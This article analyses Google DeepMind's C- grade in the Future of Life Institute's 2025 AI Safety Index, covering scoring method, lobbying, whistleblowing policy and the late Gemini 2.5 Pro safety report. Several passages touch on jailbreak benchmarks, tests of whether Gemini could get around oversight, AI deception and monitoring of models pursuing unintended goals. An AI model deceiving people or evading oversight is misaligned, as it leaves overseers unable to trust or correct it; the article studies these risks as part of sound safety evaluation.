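# Google DeepMind's C- in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, Summer 2025

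## What does the C- measure, and how was it worked out?

The AI Safety Index is a recurring report from the Future of Life Institute that grades AI companies on their safety practices, from A+ to F. The institute is an American nonprofit that Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and three others founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI. It makes grants, runs public campaigns and presses governments for regulation. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory and develops the Gemini models.

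The Future of Life Institute's second *AI Safety Index*, published on 17 July 2025, graded seven companies. Google DeepMind came third with a C-, behind Anthropic (C+) and OpenAI (C) and ahead of xAI, Meta, Zhipu AI and DeepSeek. The C- represents a score of 1.76 on the American grade-point scale, on which an F is worth 0, a D 1.0, a C 2.0, a B 3.0, an A 4.0 and an A+ 4.3. Six outside experts produced the score after reading evidence that the institute had compiled, mostly from public sources. The grade therefore measures expert opinion of Google DeepMind's visible conduct up to June 2025. The evidence included a few test results for Gemini, but most of it concerned what the company does and discloses.

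### The evidence

The institute's researchers collected evidence from 24 March to 24 June 2025. They relied mainly on material the companies had published: model cards (documents that describe a model and report its safety tests), research papers, policies, blog posts, and interviews with executives. They also used benchmark results, press reports and the work of other watchdog groups. On 28 May they emailed the companies a 34-question survey, due on 17 June, about topics on which the industry publishes little, such as whistleblowing and companies' internal use of new models. OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI replied, but Google DeepMind did not.

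The researchers sorted this material into 33 indicators, each of which is one item of evidence, such as whether a company rewards outsiders who report flaws in its models. (The Future of Life Institute's two-page summary, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), lists 34, but the grading sheets contain 33.) The indicators fall into six domains, each with its own grade.

Risk Assessment covers the tests a company runs on its flagship model, which for Google DeepMind was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The central tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Reviewers could also see whether a company had tested a helpful-only model, a version without safety training or filters, to find the most the model can do. Risk Assessment also includes third-party evaluation, or testing by people outside the company.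 Current Harms covers how well models already in use score on public safety benchmarks and resist jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards), as well as the watermarking of AI-made content and user privacy.

Safety Frameworks covers company policies on which capabilities would trigger which safeguards. Google DeepMind's policy is the Frontier Safety Framework, then at version 2.0. Existential Safety covers plans and research for keeping control of future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Governance and Accountability covers a company's legal structure, its lobbying and its whistleblowing policy, which sets out how staff can report wrongdoing or danger and how the company protects them if they do. Information Sharing covers openness, from the hidden instructions that steer a chatbot to what executives tell the public about extreme risks.

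Some of the evidence in the file had already been assessed. SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, supplied percentage scores for the safety frameworks, and the institute marked each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points. The grading sheets describe Google DeepMind as part of Google, and the evidence on lobbying and on the treatment of past whistleblowers covers the whole of Google, so the C- partly reflects the parent company's conduct.

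### The grading

The review panel had six members. Stuart Russell of Berkeley co-wrote the standard AI textbook. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, David Krueger of the University of Montreal and Tegan Maharaj of HEC Montréal are also academic AI researchers. Jessica Newman directs the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. All six volunteered, and they graded between 24 June and 9 July. Reviewers gave letter grades only in domains that matched their expertise. The institute set no weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer who thought lobbying mattered more than legal structure could grade accordingly.

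Each domain had its own written standards for the letter grades. In Risk Assessment, an A means very high confidence that the company's tests would catch dangerous capabilities in time to prevent significant harm. A C means "moderate confidence with concerning gaps", a D means low confidence, and an F means no credible basis. The standards are absolute, so in principle all seven companies could earn an A, or all could fail.

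Some domains have more demanding scales than others. A C in Current Harms means adequate safety with some moderate problems. A C in Existential Safety requires a strategy that is likely to prevent catastrophe from superintelligent AI, and an A there requires "strong quantitative guarantees", which none of the seven companies had offered. The final average nevertheless counts a C the same in both domains. The institute did not write a scale for the overall grade, so an overall C- is defined only by the calculation that produces it.

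To calculate the overall grade, the institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then took the unweighted average of the six domain scores. The calculation for Google DeepMind is below.

| Domain | Indicators | Score | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | 1.80 | C- |
| Current Harms | 8 | 2.50 | C+ |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | 1.50 | D+ |
| Existential Safety | 4 | 0.77 | D- |
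| Governance and Accountability | 5 | 1.00 | D |
| Information Sharing | 6 | 3.00 | B |
| **Total** | **33** | **10.57** | |
| **Total divided by 6** | | **1.76** | **C-** |

The same calculation reproduces the published scores of the other six companies.

The institute appears to convert scores back into letters by treating each letter's value as the minimum score for that grade. Anthropic's 2.64 got a C+, although it is closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3). OpenAI's 0.67 in Existential Safety was an F, just below the 0.7 needed for a D-. Meta's 1.65 in Current Harms was a D+ because a C- starts at 1.7.

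Under that rule, an overall C- needs a total of at least 10.2 across the six domains, and a C needs 12.0. Google DeepMind had 10.57, so losing more than 0.37 points would have lowered its grade to a D+, while a C was 1.43 points away. To gain those points in one domain, the company would have had to raise its Governance and Accountability grade from a D to a C+. Information Sharing raised the average most. Without it, the other five domains average 1.51, a D+. Leaving out Existential Safety, the weakest domain, raises the average only to 1.96, which is still a C-.

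A small disagreement on the panel could have used up the 0.37 points. According to the web version of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), individual grades stay confidential so that reviewers can be candid, and the institute doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain. The scores suggest that two reviewers graded each of five domains, because every company's score in those domains is a multiple of 0.05, as the average of two letter grades always is. The Existential Safety scores look like averages of three grades (0.77 is 2.3 divided by 3). This inference from rounding could be wrong. But if two reviewers did grade each of those five domains, one of them marking Google DeepMind a full letter lower in one domain would have lowered its score there by half a point and its overall grade to a D+.

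### Limits and objections

The most serious limit, which the Future of Life Institute itself acknowledges, is that companies decide what to disclose, so poor transparency and poor practice look much the same from outside. A company that ran a careful test but did not disclose it gets a blank entry and loses marks, as if it had run no test. The Index leaves out some practices because companies publish very little about them, including the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft. The institute also cannot verify what companies report and has to assume that they are telling the truth, so a company may gain marks by overstating what it does.

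The institute also concedes that reviewers' backgrounds affect their grades and that letting them choose their own weights "may introduce inconsistencies". The grades for safety frameworks suggest how large the effect can be. SaferAI, which weights its four headings equally, gave Meta 26%, Google DeepMind 22% and xAI 19%. The panel used the same evidence with its own weights and gave all three companies 1.5. Without the individual grades, it is impossible to tell whether the panel corrected SaferAI's scores or hid real differences between the companies.

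Some indicators rest on less thorough research than others. The institute notes that its search for evidence of how openly executives discuss extreme risks was unstructured, and that the results are incomplete and probably skewed towards prominent media reports. This indicator is part of Information Sharing, the domain that kept Google DeepMind out of the D range. The institute also acknowledges a bias towards Western habits of self-governance and disclosure, which disadvantages the two Chinese companies but has little effect on Google DeepMind's score.

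The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, openly wants binding regulation. Tegmark, its president, commented on the results web page that "the only solution is legally binding safety standards". The institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a proposed federal law dated 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before AI systems go into use and ban the most dangerous ones. The institute chose the Index's indicators, gathered the evidence, wrote the scales and picked the panel, though it did not award the grades. One indicator is lobbying on AI safety laws, and opposition to such laws counted against Google DeepMind.

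The Future of Life Institute drew the panel for its first *AI Safety Index* (2024) mainly from academia instead of industry to limit conflicts of interest, and in 2025 it again selected reviewers without such conflicts. This protects the grades from the companies' influence, but less from policy views that the panel and the institute may already share. Revanur's organisation exists to advocate regulation, and Krueger's research aims to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Someone who thinks the bills Google opposed were bad law can reasonably consider the D for governance too harsh. But removing the whole governance domain would give Google DeepMind an average of 1.91, which is still a C-.

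SaferAI, which also supplied the evidence on safety frameworks, makes a more technical criticism. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) argues that most existing assessments use criteria with no explicit link to risk management in older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper lists the Index among the existing assessments and contrasts its breadth with the depth of SaferAI's method, which applies 65 weighted criteria to a single kind of document. The criticism is partly fair for Risk Assessment, where reviewers rate how confident they feel without a set standard for what should make them confident. It is much weaker for Safety Frameworks, because SaferAI's own criteria shaped the evidence there. SaferAI's method also has a drawback, since it grades written commitments, which a company may or may not keep, while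 the Index is at least intended to cover what companies have done.

To address doubts about its method, the institute published the full grading sheets that the reviewers saw, with links to the sources. It also invited corrections and advised readers to treat the results as "one input among many". It has kept the basic design. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded companies on 37 indicators in six categories, still largely from public material, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

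## Why did Google DeepMind score below Anthropic and OpenAI?

In the Summer 2025 edition, Anthropic got a C+ (2.64), OpenAI a C (2.10), Google DeepMind a C- (1.76), xAI a D (1.23), Meta a D (1.06), Zhipu AI an F (0.62) and DeepSeek an F (0.37). The overall score is an unweighted average of six domain scores, so the gap between two companies' overall scores is the average of their gaps in the six domains.

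| Domain | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI's lead | Anthropic's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.80 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Current Harms | 2.50 | 3.00 | 2.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Safety Frameworks | 1.50 | 2.00 | 2.15 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Existential Safety | 0.77 | 0.67 | 1.00 | -0.10 | 0.23 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1.00 | 1.70 | 3.70 | 0.70 | 2.70 |
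| Information Sharing | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.70 | 0.00 | 0.70 |
| **Total** | **10.57** | **12.57** | **15.85** | **2.00** | **5.28** |

About half of Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind came from Governance and Accountability. That domain also contributed the most to OpenAI's lead, though much less than it did to Anthropic's, and without it OpenAI would still be ahead by 2.17 to 1.91. Google DeepMind beat OpenAI only in Existential Safety, by 0.1. Google DeepMind would place second only if Existential Safety counted more than 21 times as much as each of the other domains.

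### Transparency

In the institute's press release, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*, Hardin (2025) wrote that OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind "partly by improving their transparency", citing as examples OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy and the information it gave the institute. Yet the two companies tied at 3.0 in Information Sharing, the domain meant to measure openness.

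The press release is still partly right, because openness also raises scores in other domains of the Index. A published whistleblowing policy counts towards Governance and Accountability, and details about outside testing count towards Risk Assessment. OpenAI's survey answers supplied evidence for both. Google DeepMind did not answer the survey, so it missed a chance to fill gaps in several domains. But Anthropic did not answer it either and still came first.

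OpenAI had some clear advantages over Google DeepMind in Information Sharing. It had published a rulebook of about 28,000 words on how its models should behave, while Google DeepMind had no detailed equivalent. OpenAI also reported regularly on malicious use of its models, whereas the grading sheet lists one such report from Google, in January 2025. Neither company published its chatbots' hidden instructions, and both submitted safety disclosures under the G7's voluntary Hiroshima process.

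The panel's published comments do not explain why Google DeepMind tied, but the sheet suggests two reasons. In its Frontier Safety Framework, the company said it "aims to share information with appropriate government authorities" if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a serious risk that safeguards have not dealt with. The sheet lists no similar commitment from OpenAI. Google DeepMind's leaders also talk about extreme risks often. Its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has compared AI to nuclear energy and called deception by AI systems "incredibly dangerous". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, however, said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out.

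### Governance and lobbying

Google DeepMind scored 1.0 for Governance and Accountability, ahead of only Meta, which scored 0.85. Even Zhipu AI and DeepSeek, which failed overall, scored 1.35. According to the Future of Life Institute, the panel treated lobbying as a significant factor and lowered the grades of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta for opposing important AI safety laws.

The sheet covers three laws:

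- **The EU AI Act.** In 2022 and 2023, DeepMind lobbied EU institutions not to classify general-purpose AI as "high-risk", which would have brought stricter safety duties. Google argued that the label would hinder innovation and that rules should apply further down the supply chain, closer to where businesses use the technology.
- **SB 1047.** Google DeepMind opposed this 2024 California bill, which included requirements for safety tests before release. The company said the bill would burden developers and fragment regulation, and it asked for federal rules instead.
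- **The RAISE Act.** The evidence on this 2025 New York bill is weaker, because it concerns two industry groups with ties to the company, Tech:NYC and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. Both urged the governor to veto the bill.

In 2025 Google also supported federal preemption, under which national rules would override state AI laws.

Lobbying helps explain the gap with Anthropic, which cautiously supported SB 1047 after obtaining changes to it, and which opposed federal preemption. It explains much less of the gap with OpenAI, which lobbied to weaken the EU AI Act, opposed SB 1047 and supported preemption.

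Google DeepMind's legal structure differs from those of both rivals. Google is an ordinary for-profit company with public shareholders, and the sheet lists no legal commitment that would let Google DeepMind put safety before profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic can appoint a growing share of its board. OpenAI had a nonprofit parent, although the panel thought OpenAI's restructuring plans weakened its commitment to its mission.

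### Treatment of staff who raise concerns

The panel also criticised Google DeepMind for past retaliation against employees who raised concerns, and thought this could discourage others from speaking up. The three main cases come from the wider Google company, which disputes the allegations.

Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, objected in 2020 when Google told her to retract a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition about the case. Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, searched for and saved emails about how Google had treated Gebru. Google fired Mitchell in 2021, saying she had broken security policy by taking thousands of files.

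Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineering manager at Google, lost his job in March 2022 after challenging a company paper about using AI to design chips. He sued, alleging that Google had punished him for refusing to help misrepresent its technology. Google called the matter an academic dispute and defended the paper. In July 2023 a California judge refused to dismiss his claims but did not decide who was right.

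All three departures were more than three years old when the panel graded, and the institute had advised the panel to give evidence from the previous 24 months twice the weight of older evidence. The sheet also lists many complaints and resignations at OpenAI, including a dispute over exit agreements that let the company cancel former employees' shares if they criticised it. Past cases therefore probably explain little of OpenAI's lead.

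The whistleblowing policies differed more clearly. The institute rated Google DeepMind's policy 1.54 out of 10, against 3.56 for OpenAI and 2.44 for Anthropic. It estimated that a policy following the international standard, ISO 37002, would get 8.35. OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy, and it did so only after press reports about the exit agreements. For Google DeepMind, the institute had to rely mainly on the code of conduct of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

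The code scored well on reporting channels, with 10 out of 10 for having a separate channel for complaints about senior executives and 9 for the range of channels. But Google DeepMind got zero on two other points: making clear that confidentiality agreements cannot stop staff from reporting safety concerns, and protecting people who report breaches of its own safety framework. OpenAI got 7 and 5 on those points.

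As elsewhere in the Index, a zero may reflect only a lack of public evidence. The ratings also had limited influence on the domain grade. Meta's and Anthropic's policies both got 2.44, yet Meta scored 0.85 for governance and Anthropic scored 3.7.

### Risk assessment

The panel recognised Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic as the only companies making meaningful efforts to test for large-scale risks, but Google DeepMind published much less about its tests than the other two. Its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro had 17 pages, while Anthropic's for Claude 4 had 122 and OpenAI's for o3 and o4-mini had about 31.

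The page counts exaggerate the difference somewhat. Anthropic's card covers two models and includes a 29-page study of whether they behave as intended. Google DeepMind published 45 pages on its deception tests in a separate paper. But the gap is still large for severe risks alone, which take up 8 pages of Google DeepMind's card, 16 of OpenAI's and 36 of Anthropic's.

Some of Google DeepMind's testing compared well with OpenAI's. The institute rated Google DeepMind's account of its cyberattack tests as highly detailed and OpenAI's as moderately detailed. Google DeepMind used 29 challenges from an earlier set and 50 new ones, and released its test suite. For deception, it ran five tests of whether Gemini could get around oversight and seven of whether it could reason about itself and its situation. These tests measured what Gemini could do, but not whether it tended to deceive people. The institute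 rated Google DeepMind's account of its tests for biological, chemical and nuclear risks as moderately detailed, the same rating it gave OpenAI's account of its biological tests.

Google DeepMind's weaknesses were mostly in how hard it had tried to bring out the model's abilities and in who had checked the results. OpenAI and Anthropic both tested helpful-only models, which the panel called a notable best practice. Google DeepMind's model card did not mention testing one, so low scores on its tests could reflect refusals instead of inability.

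OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed how many attempts their models got at some tasks. Anthropic, for example, counted a task in its cyberattack tests as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded. Google DeepMind's model card gave no such details, so readers could not judge how close the tests came to the model's limits.

Google DeepMind wrote that outside testers had examined biological, chemical and nuclear risks, but it did not name the testers or describe their access. OpenAI named five organisations, including the British and American government AI institutes and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR had 15 days with early versions of the models. But OpenAI's testers signed confidentiality agreements and needed its approval to publish, and reviewers thought this reduced the assurance the tests could give. None of the seven companies had paid independent experts to check its own internal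 tests.

Anthropic also had an advantage as the only company to run a controlled trial with people. Groups of eight to ten participants spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte then graded the plans.

### The safety framework

SaferAI gave Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework a lower percentage score than the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) explains that 0% on a criterion means the framework does not mention it, while 100% means exemplary measures. The Future of Life Institute took the scores below from SaferAI's website on 24 June 2025.

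| SaferAI heading | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 17% | 33% | 5% | 27% | 28% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 31% | 36% | 31% | 34% | 26% |
| Risk treatment | 23% | 19% | 18% | 36% | 40% |
| Risk governance | 16% | 15% | 23% | 38% | 48% |
| **Overall** | **22%** | **26%** | **19%** | **34%** | **36%** |

The panel's own weighting may explain why Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all received 1.5. One reviewer put more weight on risk treatment and governance because, if nobody has the authority to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". Meta's lead over Google DeepMind came entirely from the other two headings. On treatment and governance alone, Google DeepMind averages 19.5%, Meta 17% and xAI 20.5%, which are close enough to justify the same grade. OpenAI's 37% and Anthropic's 44% are far ahead on either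 method.

SaferAI gave Google DeepMind's framework 90% for basing its thresholds on models of how harm could occur, the best result of the five. It gave the framework only 10% for a policy of stopping development until adequate controls are in place, while Meta got 90%. Google DeepMind got zero both for naming people responsible for each risk and for procedures to escalate incidents.

The panel praised the framework's alert thresholds, which are test results that indicate a model may be approaching a dangerous level of capability. Once a model reaches a threshold, the framework, as quoted in *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025), requires "appropriate corporate governance bodies", including the company's AGI Safety Council, to review and approve the response plan. Google's own committees therefore make the decision, and SaferAI gave the company only 10% for involving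 external auditors.

SaferAI updates its scores continuously, and they had fallen slightly by publication on 17 July. TIME reported 20% for Google DeepMind and 22% for Meta. Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in October 2024, but SaferAI had since made its method more detailed, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, told TIME that Google scored low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few firm commitments.

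### Performance on safety tests

Current Harms was Google DeepMind's second-best domain, but OpenAI and Anthropic did better. Most of the benchmark results point the same way.

| Test | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| HarmBench, one part of HELM Safety (higher is better) | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| AIR-Bench (higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
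| TrustLLM (higher is better) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Cisco jailbreak test, successful attacks (lower is better) | 64% | 86% and 26% | 36% |

HELM Safety, from Stanford, combines five tests of harmful behaviour. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored close to or above OpenAI's o3 on four of them, so almost all of the gap between them came from HarmBench, which measures resistance to jailbreaks. AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, measures how often a model refuses requests that break government rules or company policies. TrustLLM covers a wider range of qualities, such as truthfulness and fairness, and gave the three companies similar scores.

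The Cisco result is weak evidence about Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the researchers tested the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. They also tested older models from the other companies, and OpenAI's two results are for GPT-4o and o1-preview. The low HarmBench score is better evidence of a weakness against jailbreaks, because it comes from a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another test on the sheet, a public contest to attack AI agents, had no result for Gemini.

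Google DeepMind did best on watermarking. Its SynthID system places hidden patterns in AI-generated text and images. The panel considered it the most advanced system of its kind, although access to the online detector was still limited. OpenAI had developed a text watermark but had not released it, and it labelled images with metadata that users can easily remove. On privacy, Google and OpenAI trained on ordinary users' conversations by default, while Anthropic generally did not.

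### Research and plans for advanced AI

The strongest argument for ranking Google DeepMind second is its research on extreme risks. The institute counted 28 relevant publications from Google DeepMind since 2023, compared with 32 from Anthropic and 12 from OpenAI. Google DeepMind also provided many mentors for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, while OpenAI provided one.

In April 2025 Google DeepMind's safety team published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a paper of about 80,000 words on preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). The team defined AGI as AI roughly as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults. The paper concentrates on the risks that people will misuse AI and that AI will pursue goals its developers did not intend. To address the second risk, it proposes that developers train the model to behave well, then monitor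 and restrict it in case the training has failed.

The panel described Google DeepMind's safety documents as "well thought out, with a serious commitment to monitoring". But reviewers found no solid basis in them for judging the risks acceptably low. The team called its plan a roadmap and left out superintelligence, the subject of the domain's grading scale. The institute also found only an early sketch of how Google DeepMind would monitor its models during internal use, and no evidence that it had begun to do so.

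Google DeepMind therefore got 0.77 in Existential Safety, and OpenAI got 0.67. OpenAI's score reflected the panel's concern that it had lost most of its researchers in this area. The harsh grading left little room to reward better research. The seven companies' scores ranged only from 0 to 1.0 in Existential Safety, compared with 0.85 to 3.7 in Governance and Accountability. Because the domains were weighted equally, differences in governance could change the overall score much more.

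AI Lab Watch (2025), a scorecard by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, ranked Google DeepMind above OpenAI in July 2025. Anthropic scored 27%, Google DeepMind 21% and OpenAI 17%. OpenAI was slightly ahead of Google DeepMind on risk assessment (32% to 29%) and well ahead on sharing information about risks (32% to 13%). Google DeepMind led OpenAI on safety research (56% to 37%), planning (26% to 0%) and preventing AI systems from scheming against their developers (8% to 2%). The scorecard is not fully independent of the Index, which took its publication counts for the three companies from Stein-Perlman. But its priorities differ. It has no separate category for corporate governance, and safety research and scheming prevention make up more than a third of the total weight. Google DeepMind's place behind OpenAI thus depends on what an assessor chooses to measure, while Anthropic came first on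 both scorecards.

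## Was the safety documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro late, and did that lower the grade?

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card 22 days later. That card contained no results from dangerous-capability evaluations. Google added them by 9 May, 45 days after the release. Google was late by the standard of other leading companies, which usually publish such documents at launch, but its public promises set no deadline. The Future of Life Institute did not list the delay among its reasons for the C-, and it is unlikely to have changed the letter grade.

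### The timeline

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, announced Gemini 2.5 Pro in *Gemini 2.5* (2025). He wrote that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but he did not mention safety. Google opened an "experimental" version to developers and to paying subscribers of its Gemini app. That Saturday it opened the model to free users, according to 9to5Google's *Google is surprisingly rolling out Gemini 2.5 Pro (exp) to free users*.

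| Date in 2025 | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google releases the experimental version |
| 29 March | 4 | Google opens it to free users |
| 16 April | 22 | First model card, without dangerous-capability results |
| 9 May, at the latest | 45 | Fuller model card, with those results |
| 17 June | 84 | General availability and technical report |
| 24 June | 91 | The institute stops collecting evidence for the Index |
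| 17 July | 114 | The institute publishes the Index |

The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) compared the model with Gemini 1.5 Pro on five automated tests. Google reported, for example, that the new model's text broke content rules 3.6 percentage points less often. The company listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among its evaluations but gave no results for them, and wrote that a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon".

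The results appear in the 9 May update of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025). Google may have added them earlier, because this edition has a separate update for a newer version of the model, dated 6 May. Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached any of the framework's critical capability levels, at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without safeguards, but it had reached the alert threshold for helping people carry out cyberattacks. Google wrote that future models might reach the critical level "in the foreseeable future" and that it was preparing for this with more frequent testing and faster work on safeguards.

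Because of the delay, the public could use the model for at least 22 days without knowing that it had reached one of Google DeepMind's own warning levels. The company may not have known this either.

Google also recalculated the March version's ordinary safety results with improved tests. The March version's advantage over Gemini 1.5 Pro grew from 3.6 to 7.0 points for replies to text, but shrank from 4.2 to 0.8 points for replies to images.

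The technical report came out on 17 June, when Doshi (2025) announced in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models* that the model was generally available and linked to the report. By then Google had replaced the March version twice, in May and June. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025) write in *Gemini 2.5* that the generally available model was identical to the 5 June preview. The full report therefore followed the final version by 12 days, on the count most favourable to Google.

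But people had been using earlier versions since March, and the model's abilities had changed since then. On Google DeepMind's newer set of cyberattack challenges, the March and May versions each solved four of the 12 hardest. In the technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, the company reported six for versions up to 5 June.

### What Google had promised

*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025), published in Fortune, describes Google's earlier promises to report on its models. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish a report on every major public release of a model more powerful than the existing state of the art. The reports were to cover safety evaluations, including those for dangerous capabilities where disclosure would be responsible. In October 2023, Google accepted a G7 code of conduct under which companies publicly report what their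 advanced systems can and cannot do.

Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. It promised to "provide public transparency on the implementation" of its safety evaluations, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. It also promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments take part in assessing its models' risks.

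None of this wording requires a report on the day of release, so on a strict reading Google could keep its promises by publishing later. That reading fits poorly with the purpose of the White House promise, since a report on a model's limits and dangers is most useful when people start using the model. The promise also called for a report on each major release, while Google planned one full technical report for each family of models.

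The first model card's content gives more reason for complaint than its date. Google had agreed to report dangerous-capability evaluations unless disclosure would be irresponsible, but the April card left them out. Google published such results for Gemini 2.5 Pro within weeks, so that exception does not easily explain the omission. If the tests were unfinished in April, Google had no results to report, but it had also released the model before completing them.

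Google's position was weakest on outside testing. Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government AI institutes had evaluated the model, and the company did not answer. The Seoul wording sets no deadline for explaining outside testing either, but declining to answer a direct question about it is hard to reconcile with a promise to explain.

### The criticism and Google's replies

Criticism began soon after the launch. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* called the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and contrasted Google with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, which had published system cards. Google researchers had been among the first to propose this kind of documentation, in a 2019 paper on model cards.

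Google first defended the lack of a model card by calling the model "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, who directs product management for Gemini, gave TechCrunch this explanation, according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. The label would be more persuasive for a small trial, but Google had advertised the model as its most intelligent, sold access to it through a subscription and then opened it to free users within four days.

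On 2 April a Google DeepMind spokesperson told Fortune that the company had tested the model before release and that a model card and further safety information were "forthcoming". The card still had not appeared a week later, when Nolan and Kahn published their article. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told them nobody would accept a car or plane whose maker rushed it to market and looked into safety afterwards.

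Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the first card "meager" and saw "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that Bankston thought Google might not have finished its safety tests, or might have adopted a policy of withholding results until a model reached all users.

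Google replied that any suggestion it had broken its commitments was "inaccurate". It now called the model a "preview", available through certain Google products with some limits on use, and promised a fuller report once the final version was generally available. The "preview" was the same model as the experimental version of 25 March, according to a footnote in Google's May card.

Bankston's first explanation remains plausible. In April, Google listed the Frontier Safety Framework tests among the evaluations it had carried out "prior to release". In the May edition, Google dropped that phrase and wrote that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical capability level.

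The framework allows this kind of reasoning. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds well below the critical levels so that if one model stays under a threshold, the models developed before the next round of tests should stay under the critical level. The company could therefore have released Gemini 2.5 Pro before completing the full tests and still followed its own policy, though the changed wording does not prove that it did so.

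In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers revived the dispute by signing an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. They called the delay "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. They also objected to how little detail the first model card contained and to Google's refusal to confirm whether the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model.

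Google DeepMind answered that it was keeping its commitments, including those made in Seoul. It said its models undergo rigorous checks, "including by U.K. AISI and other third-party testers", and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. This statement, made five months after the release, confirmed the British institute's involvement but did not give its date. Google told TIME that it had shared the model with the institute only after 25 March.

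Google DeepMind's technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, supports the lawmakers' concern about timing. According to the report, outside groups had several weeks of access to the version dated 6 May, six weeks after the first public release. The groups did not test the final version. The company paid them and let them design their own tests, and they could switch off the same safety filters as ordinary developers.

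Much of the disagreement is about what counts as deployment. If a model is deployed once the public can use it, Google deployed Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and documented it late, but if deployment means general availability, the full report arrived on time. The lawmakers asked Google to adopt the first definition, commit to a timetable for future safety reports, and name its outside testers and the dates of their work. The first definition is more sensible for a safety promise, because someone can misuse a preview as easily as a finished product.

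### The effect on the C-

The April criticism came early enough to affect the Index, unlike the lawmakers' letter. But the published findings do not give the delay as a reason for Google DeepMind's grade, and none of the 33 indicators measures the time between a model's release and its documentation. The Future of Life Institute's four recommendations to the company did not concern timing either. They covered its whistleblowing policy, tests of models without safeguards, outside evaluation, and coordination between the safety team and Google's policy team.

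The closest the grading sheets come to mentioning late documentation is a note that Google considered the current release a preview and had promised a technical report once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. The note contains no criticism. The institute wrote that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had "marginally improved the quality of their model cards", and the panel gave Google DeepMind a B for Information Sharing.

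A reviewer could still have marked Google DeepMind down for the delay. The indicator for dangerous-capability evaluations covers whether developers test their models before deploying them, so anyone who shared Bankston's suspicion had a reason to do so. Most of the reviewers' comments are unpublished, so this can't be ruled out.

The delay may also have lowered the score indirectly. Google published the technical report a week before the institute stopped collecting evidence, but the sheet still listed it as forthcoming and relied on the model card. Reviewers using the sheet would therefore have missed details that the Index specifically assesses.

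| Item | Grading sheet | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts allowed in cyberattack tests | None mentioned | 10 to 50 per challenge |
| Tools available in those tests | None mentioned | Running commands and Python scripts |
| Outside testing | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with no details | Also cyberattacks, scheming and societal risks, with a summary of methods and findings |

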